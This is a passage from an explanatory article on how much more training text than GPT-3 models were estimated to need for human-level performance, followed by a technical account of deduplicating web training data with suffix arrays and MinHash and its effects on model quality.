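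The square-root figure has problems too, because it combines a curve from one set of experiments with a rule from another. By the Chinchilla rule, GPT-3 was trained on too little text. The computing power used to train it would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Multiplying those 1 trillion tokens by 1,500 gives 1,500 trillion, about 5,000 times what GPT-3 actually trained on.

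The exponent for how much text should grow also varies with the training data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists values from many studies, including three from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek got 0.55 on an early version of its own training text, 0.476 on a later version and 0.422 on a public collection of web pages. Raising Gwern's 2.2 million to these powers gives 3,100, 1,000 and 480 times more text.

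The result depends most on the assumption that human-level loss is half of GPT-3's, which none of these adjustments change. Gwern chose it as a rough guess and thought the real gap was probably larger, because the data sets behind such comparisons tend to be narrow. If people's loss were a quarter below GPT-3's, at 1.30, reaching it on the same curve would take only 400 times more computing power and, by the square-root rule, 20 times more text.

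### Starting from the brain

Cotra's report on transformative AI sets the model's size by how much computation a brain does, so it doesn't have to choose a target loss. Its median requirement of 22 trillion data points is about 73 times the number of tokens GPT-3 trained on.

However, a data point in the report is not always a token. In some of its scenarios, a model must act for a long time, up to several years in the most extreme cases, before it gets feedback on its performance. That whole period counts as one data point. Treating 22 trillion data points as 22 trillion tokens assumes that predicting the next token is good enough training for everything else.

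Cotra took the scaling law largely from Kaplan and colleagues, and assumed that data grows as model size to the power 0.8. After Chinchilla, that power became 1. A model 100,000 times bigger than today's would need 10,000 times more data under the old rule and 100,000 times more under the new one. One reader redid the calculation with the new power and with Chinchilla's figure of 21.2 trillion tokens for a model of 1 trillion parameters, in place of the old median of about 160 billion. This raised the median computing power by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times.

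*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) shows each step of a similar calculation:

1. A second of brain activity is worth somewhere between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> calculations.
2. A model does about 10 calculations per parameter each time it runs, so matching one second of brain activity takes 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> parameters.
3. The brain may have got everything it can out of its size, while an efficiently trained model stops short of that. To match the brain's loss, the model has to be about twice as big.
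4. Kaplan's formula then gives the amount of data for a model of that size.

The result is 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> data points, a range of 14 orders of magnitude. Much of the width comes from allowing for tasks other than language, where the constants in the formula could be very different. With Kaplan's constants for text, the range narrows to between 3 trillion and 5,200 trillion tokens, or 11 to 17,000 times what GPT-3 trained on. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the range becomes 130 to 1.3 million times that amount. Both ranges include "three to four orders of magnitude", but they are wide enough to include many other estimates too.

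The main objection is that evolution had no reason to follow the Chinchilla rule. Doubling a model's size takes the same extra computing power as doubling its training text. For an animal, a bigger brain uses more energy, while twice as much experience means a childhood twice as long and more chances to die before having children. If the extra experience was the greater burden, brains are bigger than they would need to be if animals had more to learn from. A smaller model with more data could then match them, and the calculation should not start from the brain's size.

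One reply was that evolution presumably also favored making the most of limited resources, so the comparison is reasonable, and that the uncertainty could just as well push the estimate up as down. This reply seems weak, because the objection gives a specific reason why the balance would differ, while the reply gives no reason for an error in the other direction. Another participant did offer such a reason, arguing that brains come with structure from evolution, so the training data should include the experience of all our ancestors. But the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, far too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

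A simpler objection is that people can estimate directly how much data a brain uses, without a scaling law. The middle estimate for a 20-year-old is 145 million words, or about 190 million tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts that a model with one parameter for each connection in the brain, trained on that much text, would have a loss of about 3.7, far worse than GPT-3's 2.00. This is far outside the formula's range, since its smallest training set had 5 billion tokens. Still, people write and reason better than GPT-3 did, so either brains learn from words much more efficiently than these models or they get a great deal of help from other kinds of experience.

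*Fermi estimate of future training runs* allows for this by treating its figures as upper bounds. If a brain-sized model with enough data would do at least as well as a brain, the calculated amount of data is enough, but a model might need much less. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers the forecast in Cotra's report, centred on the 2050s, too late to still be plausible. That forecast also depended on spending, chip prices and progress in training methods, so an error in the date doesn't by itself show that 22 trillion data points was too many.

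## What counts as human level, and how the estimates have fared

Any estimate of how much more text a model needs to reach human level requires a number for human level. Researchers have based that number on how well people predict text, how long a model's writing could pass for a person's, and how people score on tests. GPT-3 needs no extra text to reach the first target and from 20 times to tens of millions of times more to reach the second. For the third, the amount depends on the test.

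### Predicting the next word

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess a passage letter by letter, with capitals and punctuation removed, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. He estimated from the counts that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter. A bit is about 0.69 nats and a token is about four characters, so the range is roughly 1.7 to 3.6 nats per token. The low end is about the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, and the high end is far above the 2.00 nats that the formula gives for GPT-3. The range is therefore too wide to show whether people predict better than GPT-3.

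Some later figures looked more precise than they were. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro put people's perplexity at 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and a predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as unsure as someone choosing among 12 equally likely words. By Kaplan's formula, GPT-3 would need only about eight times more text to close that gap. But Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that the 12 comes from a study by Shen and colleagues (2017) in which participants rated sentences from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human" and didn't predict any words. Shen and colleagues got the 12 by fitting a curve to the ratings of some small models and extending it far beyond them to the rating of human writing.

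Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked 60 people to guess each next token in random passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The participants were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, also beat every participant. Practice barely helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

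Part of the gap may come from the tokens, since people aren't used to guessing fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But that filter also removes many rare names, and models have an advantage on those because they have learned so many. People also did worse in a similar test on speech. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) had 50 people predict the words of a podcast transcript, and as a group they got 28% right, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

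People's first guesses at the next token aren't enough to calculate their loss, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the Redwood team ran a second test. They showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by the smallest GPT-2. Each person rated how likely one of the two was to be the real token, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. The team estimated people's loss from 1,640 of these comparisons, and it was higher than the smallest GPT-2's.

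This result is rougher than the first. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and the method penalises people who are bad at turning a hunch into a percentage, even when the hunch is good. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is high but don't claim to know its value.

Even so, Gwern's estimate assumed that people's loss was about half of GPT-3's, but these tests suggest that people's loss is higher than GPT-3's. If so, GPT-3 needed no extra text to reach human level at prediction, and much smaller models had already reached that level, including some that could barely keep a story consistent for a paragraph.

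Human prediction loss is a poor marker of human ability because a model can beat it long before it can do what people do. To predict well, a model has to spread probability over everything that might plausibly come next, including the author's spelling habits and which of forty small towns a news story is about, while a writer needs only one sensible continuation. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning details that don't improve its writing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have beaten people on the Redwood tests by storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

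### Writing that passes for a person's

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set a harder target. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists who wrote the real ones. They call this the Direct Approach because it works from the scaling law rather than from brain size.

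Barnett had earlier treated the irreducible loss as roughly human level. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, his post introducing the Direct Approach, points out that by the Chinchilla formula a model reaches this loss only with infinite computing power. The Direct Approach instead calculates how close a model must get to the irreducible loss to count as human level.

Suppose the irreducible loss is the true unpredictability of human text. Whatever loss a model has above it then measures how much the model's text differs from people's. It is also the average amount of evidence each token gives an ideal judge about who wrote the text. The judge starts at even odds, updates them after every token and stops at, say, 90% confidence. For that threshold, the number of tokens the judge needs is about

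k = 1.76 × S / (L − E)

- k is the average number of tokens a human expert reads before reaching 90% confidence.
- L − E is the model's loss minus the irreducible loss.
- S is the slowdown, or how many times more tokens a human expert needs than an ideal judge.

GPT-3's loss is 0.31 nats above the irreducible loss, so an ideal judge would need only about six tokens to tell its text from human writing. Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, built a forecast on their method. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53, so an expert would need about 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. A typical scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens by Epoch AI's count. To pass for a scientist over a whole paper, GPT-3 would have to cut that 0.31-nat gap by a factor of about 19.

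The next table converts this into an amount of text, as a multiple of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. It assumes the best split of computing power between model size and text, and uses both the original Chinchilla constants and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Slowdown | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 million times | 200,000 times |
| 53 | 140,000 times | 2,000 times |
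| 290 | 320 times | 20 times |

The middle figure for the refit is between three and four orders of magnitude, but this means little when the figures around it range from 20 to 54,000,000. The slowdowns of 10 and 290 are roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI had no reliable measurements of the slowdown and calls it perhaps the most subjective number in its model. Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that would measure it, in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it.

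The published results are given in computing power. Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI was 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> calculations with 2022 methods, when the largest training runs took about 10<sup>25</sup>. He considered 10<sup>40</sup> a reasonable hard upper limit. Epoch AI added trends in spending, chips and training methods, and got a median date of 2029, with a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2084 or not at all. Barnett thought the most likely outcome was that the approach would turn out useless for forecasting, though he expected the existing alternatives to be worse.

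Barnett and Besiroglu treat their result as an upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person. For example, a program can play excellent Go in a style that any expert would recognise as a machine's. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, wanted them to state more prominently that the result is an upper bound, since readers could easily take it for a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI also lowered its estimates of the computing power needed, because it expects that somebody may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than imitating human text.

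The upper bound could still be too low, because Chinchilla's irreducible loss may be only the lowest loss that one kind of model can reach on one collection of text. If the text's true unpredictability is lower, the models differ from people by more than the formula implies, and an expert could spot them sooner.

The kind of text matters too. One reader of Barnett's post pointed out that developers have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can get. More text about other subjects might lower the average loss without making a model better at science. Barnett acknowledges that a formula fitted to internet text may not predict well how models learn scientific reasoning, which is a serious problem when the target is a scientific paper.

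### Scores on tests

Tests avoid the problem of interpreting loss, because people and models can answer the same questions. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) used a test to estimate how many words a model needs for human-level grammar. They trained 125 LSTMs, an older design than the one GPT uses, on 2 to 80 million words of Wikipedia. The test checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "the author has books" than to "the author have books".

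Trained on at least 10 million words, the models matched the verb to its subject more than 99% of the time when the verb came straight after the subject. Their accuracy levelled off at around 70% on phrases such as "the movies the security guard has", where the verb must match "guard", not "movies".

To estimate how much more text the models would need, van Schijndel and colleagues assumed that every further doubling of the training text would remove the same share of the remaining errors as the doubling from 20 to 40 million words. On that assumption, the models would need more than 10 billion words to match people on each construction where they still trailed. This is 125 times their largest training set and roughly 100 times what a 13-year-old has heard and read. They would need trillions of words to reach near-perfect accuracy on most of these constructions.

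They meant this as a conservative estimate, since they had extrapolated from an unusually large improvement. For sentences such as "the authors know many different languages and have books", the estimate was 10 billion words. Extrapolating from the improvement between 10 and 20 million words instead raised it to an absurd 4 × 10<sup>78</sup>. For several other constructions, the same doubling of text made the models slightly worse, so by this method no amount of text would have been enough.

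The next year, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) found in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* that a different kind of model needed far less text. They tested 12 versions of RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, trained on 1 million to 1 billion words, and the standard version, trained on about 30 billion. On the grammar test BLiMP, RoBERTa scored within 9 percentage points of people after training on 100 million words. Training on 300 times as much text added only another 6 points.

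The comparison with the LSTMs isn't exact, because RoBERTa can use the words after a gap as well as those before it, and BLiMP is a different test. But the estimate dropped from 10 billion words to around 100 million when the model and test changed, so it is not a fixed requirement for learning grammar.

Zhang and colleagues also tested skills that took much more text to learn. They used SuperGLUE, a set of tasks such as answering questions about a passage, and Winograd sentences, in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

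| Skill | When RoBERTa learned it |
|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 90% of the improvement by about 10 million words |
| Agreement, such as "the author has" | Nearly all the improvement between 1 and 10 million words |
| Links between distant words, as in "what did she say he ate?" | 90% of the improvement between 1 and 100 million words |
| Winograd sentences | Clear improvement only between 1 and 30 billion words |
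| Most SuperGLUE tasks | Fastest improvement after 1 billion words, still improving at 30 billion |

Zhang and colleagues expected SuperGLUE scores to keep improving with 10 to 100 times more text. So a model trained on roughly as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered could learn most of the grammar in these tests but little of the common sense. A single figure for "human-level language" would not show that difference.

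Even a model that comes within 9 points of people on BLiMP may know less grammar than its score suggests. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, trained very simple models on transcripts of speech to children. These models only count runs of up to five words or parts of speech, yet at least one beat a neural network trained on the same transcripts in about a third of BLiMP's 67 sentence types. Many BLiMP items are easy to pass without understanding sentence structure. For example, four of the six sets on subject and verb agreement put the verb right beside its subject. On sentences taken from linguistics research, the neural models' judgements didn't match those of native speakers.

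In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against loss for the eight models of different sizes that OpenAI tested when it released GPT-3, then extended the trends. His scale ran from random guessing to his estimate of the maximum possible score. Most scores rose smoothly as loss fell, but some, including arithmetic, did not. His best guess was that models would approach the maximum at around the size in Cotra's median scenario. Cotra's median data requirement was about 73 times the number of tokens used to train GPT-3, well short of three orders of magnitude.

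Using the Chinchilla formula and scores on BIG-bench, the blogger dynomight estimated that "maximum accuracy" might take "3 or 4 orders of magnitude" more text than the largest training sets of the time. Those sets had about a trillion tokens, so the multiple relative to GPT-3's training set would be about 3,300 to 33,000. But maximum accuracy on BIG-bench is well above human level, because people score only around 80. In the same post, dynomight expected a lot of improvement from 10 or 100 times more text.

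Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* later tested this kind of extrapolation by hiding the results of newer models and predicting them from older ones. Computing power predicted overall scores moderately well and individual tasks less well. An extrapolated average is thus a reasonable guide to general progress, but it can't show when a model will match people at a particular job.

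### The record to late 2026

Qwen3, which has the largest documented training set, trained on 120 times as many tokens as GPT-3. This increase shrinks the data term about fourfold in the original Chinchilla formula and about sixfold in the refit. An estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 times GPT-3's text amounts to 300 to 3,000 trillion tokens, and no developer has reported training on close to that many.

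Models have nevertheless reached levels that would have seemed superhuman in 2020. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI had declared the test saturated.

The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's range. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that they often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours.

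This is strong evidence against any claim that models need thousands of times more text than GPT-3 before they can match experts at difficult work. It is much weaker evidence against the scaling laws, which predict loss rather than mathematics scores. It doesn't refute the Direct Approach either, because reaching a target early is consistent with an upper bound, and the approach's median date of 2029 hasn't come yet.

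The record is also a poor test of what text alone can do, because developers changed much else at the same time. They added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They also trained models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models, and let models use more computing power while answering a question. Wiblin argues that this last change contributed less than people had believed.

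Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding. FrontierMath and METR's tasks test those subjects, so the most striking results come from skills that developers can improve without collecting more web text. These results show that people who expected more text to be the only way to improve models were wrong. Nobody has trained a GPT-3 with 1,000 times more text and no other changes, so we don't know how good it would be.

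The growth in text could also be larger than it looks, because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their token counts. The bottom of the 1,000 to 10,000 range is 300 trillion tokens, only about eight times Qwen3's total, and a closed model might already have reached it if synthetic text and repeated passes are counted. But if that much text were necessary, as the estimates claim, every model that matches experts would have to be above the bottom of the range, and there is no evidence of this.

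### Where people still lead

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a clear definition of success, which most jobs lack. Wiblin describes several attempts to test models on messier work, including a simulated vending machine business and a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. As of July 2026, models still struggled to run a business. Stronger models have come out since, but Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AI.

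METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so trying again helps only with the middle third. The human times also come from people who had never seen the software before. Wiblin suggests that somebody who works on it every day could finish some tasks in a tenth of the time, so a 12-hour task would take them little more than an hour.

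People also keep learning on the job. A new employee can pick up how a shop works in a few weeks, from far fewer words than a model trains on. Wiblin saw no progress on this kind of continual learning before models' coding ability jumped at the end of 2025, and thinks the jump came from more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning instead.

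## Duplicate text on the web

Most of the text in a large web archive is a copy of something else in the archive. Deleting copies before training usually improves a model, but deleting all of them can make it worse, because pages the archive saved many times are often better than pages it saved once.

### Where the copies come from

Common Crawl, the archive behind many open training sets, periodically saves a new snapshot of the web and had released 100 of them by 2024. A page that nobody has edited for years can therefore appear dozens of times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles from Common Crawl, 79 million of them in English. Keeping only the latest version from each web address reduced the English articles to 21 million.

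Websites also copy each other. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two news stories that were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)", for the Associated Press. Other sites fill in a template, so one page advertised flights from Halifax to Basel and another used nearly the same words for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports groups of hundreds of thousands of template pages, such as tax calculators that differ only in the place and the rate. Mirror sites, plagiarism and standard software licences add more duplicates.

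Sometimes only part of a page is duplicated. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found one drop-down menu of month names 156,000 times in Common Crawl. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a web data set whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates.

Collections of old books contain far fewer duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 298,102 Polish documents from before 1918. The same kind of duplicate search that removes most of a web archive removed 418 of these documents, or 0.2% of the text. It would have missed some duplicates, since a clean transcription and a faulty scan of the same book share few word sequences.

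### Finding repeated passages

A billion pages make about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Lee and colleagues avoid this by sorting the text, using a structure called a suffix array:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence of tokens.
2. List every suffix, meaning the text from some position to the end. The suffixes of "banana" are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a".
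3. Sort the suffixes alphabetically. This gives "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana".
4. Compare each suffix with the next one in the list. "Ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana".
5. Wherever two neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens, delete the shared passage from one of the documents.

Sorting the suffixes puts all the copies of a passage next to each other, so one pass through the list finds them. The computer stores only each suffix's starting position, which takes 8 bytes per token.

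For a trillion tokens that is still 8 terabytes, so developers usually split the text into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. Copies in different shards then go unnoticed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out what this does to a passage with C copies spread at random over N shards. If each shard deletes every copy of any passage it contains more than once, the expected share of copies that survive is

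(1 − 1/N)<sup>C−1</sup>

With 100 shards, an average of 99% of the copies remain when a passage appears twice, and 37% remain when it appears 100 times. A passage that appears 1,000 times would usually disappear altogether. The number of shards therefore affects which text the model trains on, though developers may choose it just to fit their computers.

### Finding near-copies of whole pages

A suffix array can miss two template pages if the names and dates in them break up every run of 50 tokens. For these, developers use MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. Take these two sentences:

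- The council will vote on the new bridge on Monday
- The council will vote on the new bridge on Tuesday

Each contains eight three-word sequences. They share seven, and each has one of its own, so there are nine different sequences in total. The overlap score, known as the Jaccard index, is the number of shared sequences divided by this total, which is 7/9, or about 0.78.

Working this out for every pair of pages would take too long, so MinHash gives each page a short signature instead. It uses hash functions, which turn text into random-looking numbers but always give the same number for the same text. For each function, the signature records only the smallest number that any sequence on the page produces. The numbers below are made up.

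| Sequence | Found in | First hash | Second hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| the council will | both | 62 | 35 |
| council will vote | both | 17 | 80 |
| will vote on | both | 91 | 48 |
| vote on the | both | 44 | 73 |
| on the new | both | 8 | 59 |
| the new bridge | both | 75 | 21 |
| new bridge on | both | 53 | 96 |
| bridge on Monday | Monday | 29 | 12 |
| bridge on Tuesday | Tuesday | 86 | 67 |
| **Smallest, Monday sentence** | | **8** | **12** |
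| **Smallest, Tuesday sentence** | | **8** | **21** |

The smallest numbers agree for the first hash and differ for the second. They agree whenever the smallest of all nine numbers belongs to a shared sequence. Each of the nine sequences is equally likely to get the smallest number, and seven are shared, so the chance of agreement is 7/9, the same as the overlap score. With enough hash functions, the fraction for which the smallest numbers agree is a good estimate of the overlap.

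The next step, locality-sensitive hashing, finds likely matches without comparing every pair of signatures. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions and divided the results into 14 groups of eight. If two pages have the same eight numbers in any group, they count as duplicates. A computer can find these by sorting the pages on each group in turn. For an overlap of s, the chance of a match is

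1 − (1 − s<sup>8</sup>)<sup>14</sup>

This gives the two council sentences an 87% chance of matching. If the second sentence had "old" instead of "new", three sequences would change, the overlap would drop to 5/11, and the chance of a match would fall to 2.5%. Changing one word matters much less on a full page. Real systems mostly use five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle of a 500-word page leaves an overlap of 98%.

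More hash functions give a sharper cut-off but take more computing power. The next table compares FineWeb's settings with those of an earlier data set, RefinedWeb, which used 9,000 hashes in 450 groups of 20.

| Overlap | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

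Finally, the program gathers matching pages into clusters and keeps one page from each. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three go into the same cluster, even if A and C don't match. Some developers check the matches before clustering. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) requires an estimated overlap of at least 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter check that counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one page into the other.

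### How much of the web is duplicate

Lee and colleagues counted two documents as near-duplicates if MinHash matched them and the edits needed to turn one into the other came to less than a fifth of the longer one's length. By that definition, 3% of documents in C4 and 14% in RealNews, a collection of news articles, had a near-duplicate. Repeated passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in RealNews. The makers of both data sets had already removed some duplicates, so these figures measure the duplication that simpler methods missed, not how much of the web is duplicate.

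In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) filtered Common Crawl and recorded how much remained after each step. Removing blocked sites and pages in other languages left 48% of the archive. Rules against spam, menus and other unusable text left 23%, and deduplication left about 12%. Duplicates were therefore about 12% of the whole archive but half of the English text that passed the filters. The second figure is more useful because the text removed by the filters is unsuitable for training an English model.

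Recent collections combine more snapshots and contain more duplicates. The table gives the share that each search removed.

| Collection | What counted as a duplicate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, after filtering | Near-identical page, repeated passage or web address already used | 50% of tokens |
| *Olmo 3* (2025), web pages | Near-identical pages and repeated text, in three stages | 75% of documents |
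| CuraWeb, English pages from 2013 to 2024 | Exactly the same document | 78% of documents |
| FineWeb-Edu, the version Wang and colleagues used | Near-identical page in any snapshot | 84% of tokens |

CuraWeb used the strictest definition of a duplicate, under which two pages that differed by a single character counted as different. Even so, only 41.4 billion of 184.9 billion documents were different from all the others.

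About half of the duplicate text in FineWeb comes from Common Crawl collecting the same pages repeatedly, rather than from people copying each other. After basic filtering, the dataset's 96 snapshots held about 36 trillion tokens of English. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and removing them across all snapshots left 4 trillion. So roughly 16 trillion tokens were copies of other pages in the same snapshot, and another 16 trillion were copies of pages from other snapshots.

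These totals also affect scaling-law estimates. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model trains on each token once, so a 36-trillion-token archive with 4 trillion distinct tokens can't count as 36 trillion tokens of new text.

Even 4 trillion may be too high, because a search for near-identical pages leaves repeated lines in place. After Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate pages from FineWeb-Edu, only 54% of the remaining text was in lines that occurred once, and 11% was in lines with more than 20 copies.

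### What duplicates do to a model

Models are more likely to memorise text that they train on many times. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, then had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one epoch, 1.9% of the tokens written by the model trained on the original C4 were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training set, compared with less than 0.2% for the models trained on deduplicated text. Given the first 32 tokens of a document that had duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time.

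The models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text at least as well as those trained on the original, even though they had less text to learn from. They still memorised some passages. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests this is because any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies.

Duplicates can also make a model look better than it is, because the training set may contain copies of the held-out text used to measure its loss. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's held-out documents and 14.4% of RealNews's had near-copies in the training set. An older model, Transformer-XL, had a perplexity of 10 on held-out sentences with a near-copy in its training set and 24 on those without one.

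Test questions also turn up in training text. According to an analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, C4 contains up to 14.4% of the questions in some standard tests word for word. Developers therefore search separately for test questions, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes. Removing duplicate pages isn't enough, because a long page can include a short test passage and still have a low overlap with it. In about 6% of the test documents sampled for *Wieszcz-XIX*, at least half of the text still appeared in the training set after duplicates were removed.

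Copies also use up some of the model's capacity. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small, repeated sample. They varied the sample's size and the number of repeats but kept its share at 10%.

A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, performing about as well as a model half its size. Repeating a large sample a few times or a tiny sample thousands of times did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when the repeated sample is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses much of the model's capacity.

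The damage was greater for copying, which models use to pick up a pattern from the text in front of them. The test for this was the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When repeated text made up only 3% of training, models performed as if they were up to three times smaller on this test, but at most 15% smaller on ordinary text.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training each model on the amount of text that Chinchilla recommends for it. Repeated text again made up 10% of training. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters, repeating a sample roughly 100 to 150 times did the most harm. The resulting model was no better than one trained on unique text with two thirds of the computing power.

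If the repeated tokens had just been useless, they should have wasted about 10% of the computing power. The waste was equivalent to a third, so the model would have done better without them. That fraction is uncertain because it comes from converting the model's prediction error to computing power with a curve fitted to six models. The prediction error rose by only 1% to 4% in the worst cases.

Both experiments suggest that it takes fewer repeats to harm larger models, but it isn't clear how far this trend goes. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolate that text repeated just twice would noticeably damage models of GPT-3's size, though they expect less damage if the models train on more than 100 billion tokens. The formula Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted gives an impossible value, less than one, for the most harmful number of repeats in models with more than about 62 billion parameters. They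 don't treat it as an exact prediction for models that large.

Web text is also duplicated unevenly, so the benefit of removing duplicates varies. Penedo and colleagues applied RefinedWeb's deduplication to several other data sets. On OSCAR-22.01, a web data set with no earlier deduplication, it removed 61% of the text and raised the average test score from 52.7% to 55.6%. On C4, it removed 8% and added only 0.2 points. On the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books and other sources, it added 1.1 points, although the developers of the Pythia models had found little benefit from deduplicating that data set.

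*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts 139 million documents in the Pile that belong to groups of exact duplicates, and notes that the Pile's makers deliberately included some sources more than once.

### When removing duplicates makes models worse

After these results, Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, expected that removing more duplicates would give better models. They began with the newest of their 96 snapshots and worked backwards, deleting any page that matched one they had already kept. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens sampled from the 4 trillion that remained. It scored only slightly better than a model trained without deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

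To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from late 2013, from which they had kept 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion as duplicates. They removed duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on those and another on the text they had kept. The model trained on the discarded text performed better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

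Next they deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on this data matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They also tried milder ways to remove the copies that remained across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line, but all of them made the models worse.

Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing copies in huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of near-identical pages. Removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 pages, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. This fits the 2013 result. A useful article that stays online for ten years appears in many snapshots, while a spam page may disappear after one. Deduplicating each snapshot separately keeps dozens of copies of the article and one of the spam page. Deduplicating across all snapshots keeps one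 copy of each, so spam makes up more of the training set.

So the number of snapshots that contain a page is a rough sign of its quality. It also depends on the page's age, since a good article published last month has not had time to appear in many snapshots.

The experiment doesn't show that leaving the copies in is harmless at full scale. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of the 20 trillion, so a page that appears in all 96 snapshots would appear in the sample less than twice on average. The whole data set would contain 96 copies of it, about the number of repeats that most harmed the 800-million-parameter model in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment. Penedo and colleagues simulated the sampling and acknowledge that small training runs make the effect of duplicates hard to measure.

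More recent work supports the idea that the number of copies matters. Wang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models on about 295 billion tokens from different versions of FineWeb-Edu and averaged their scores on eight tests.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu without further deduplication | 51.89 |
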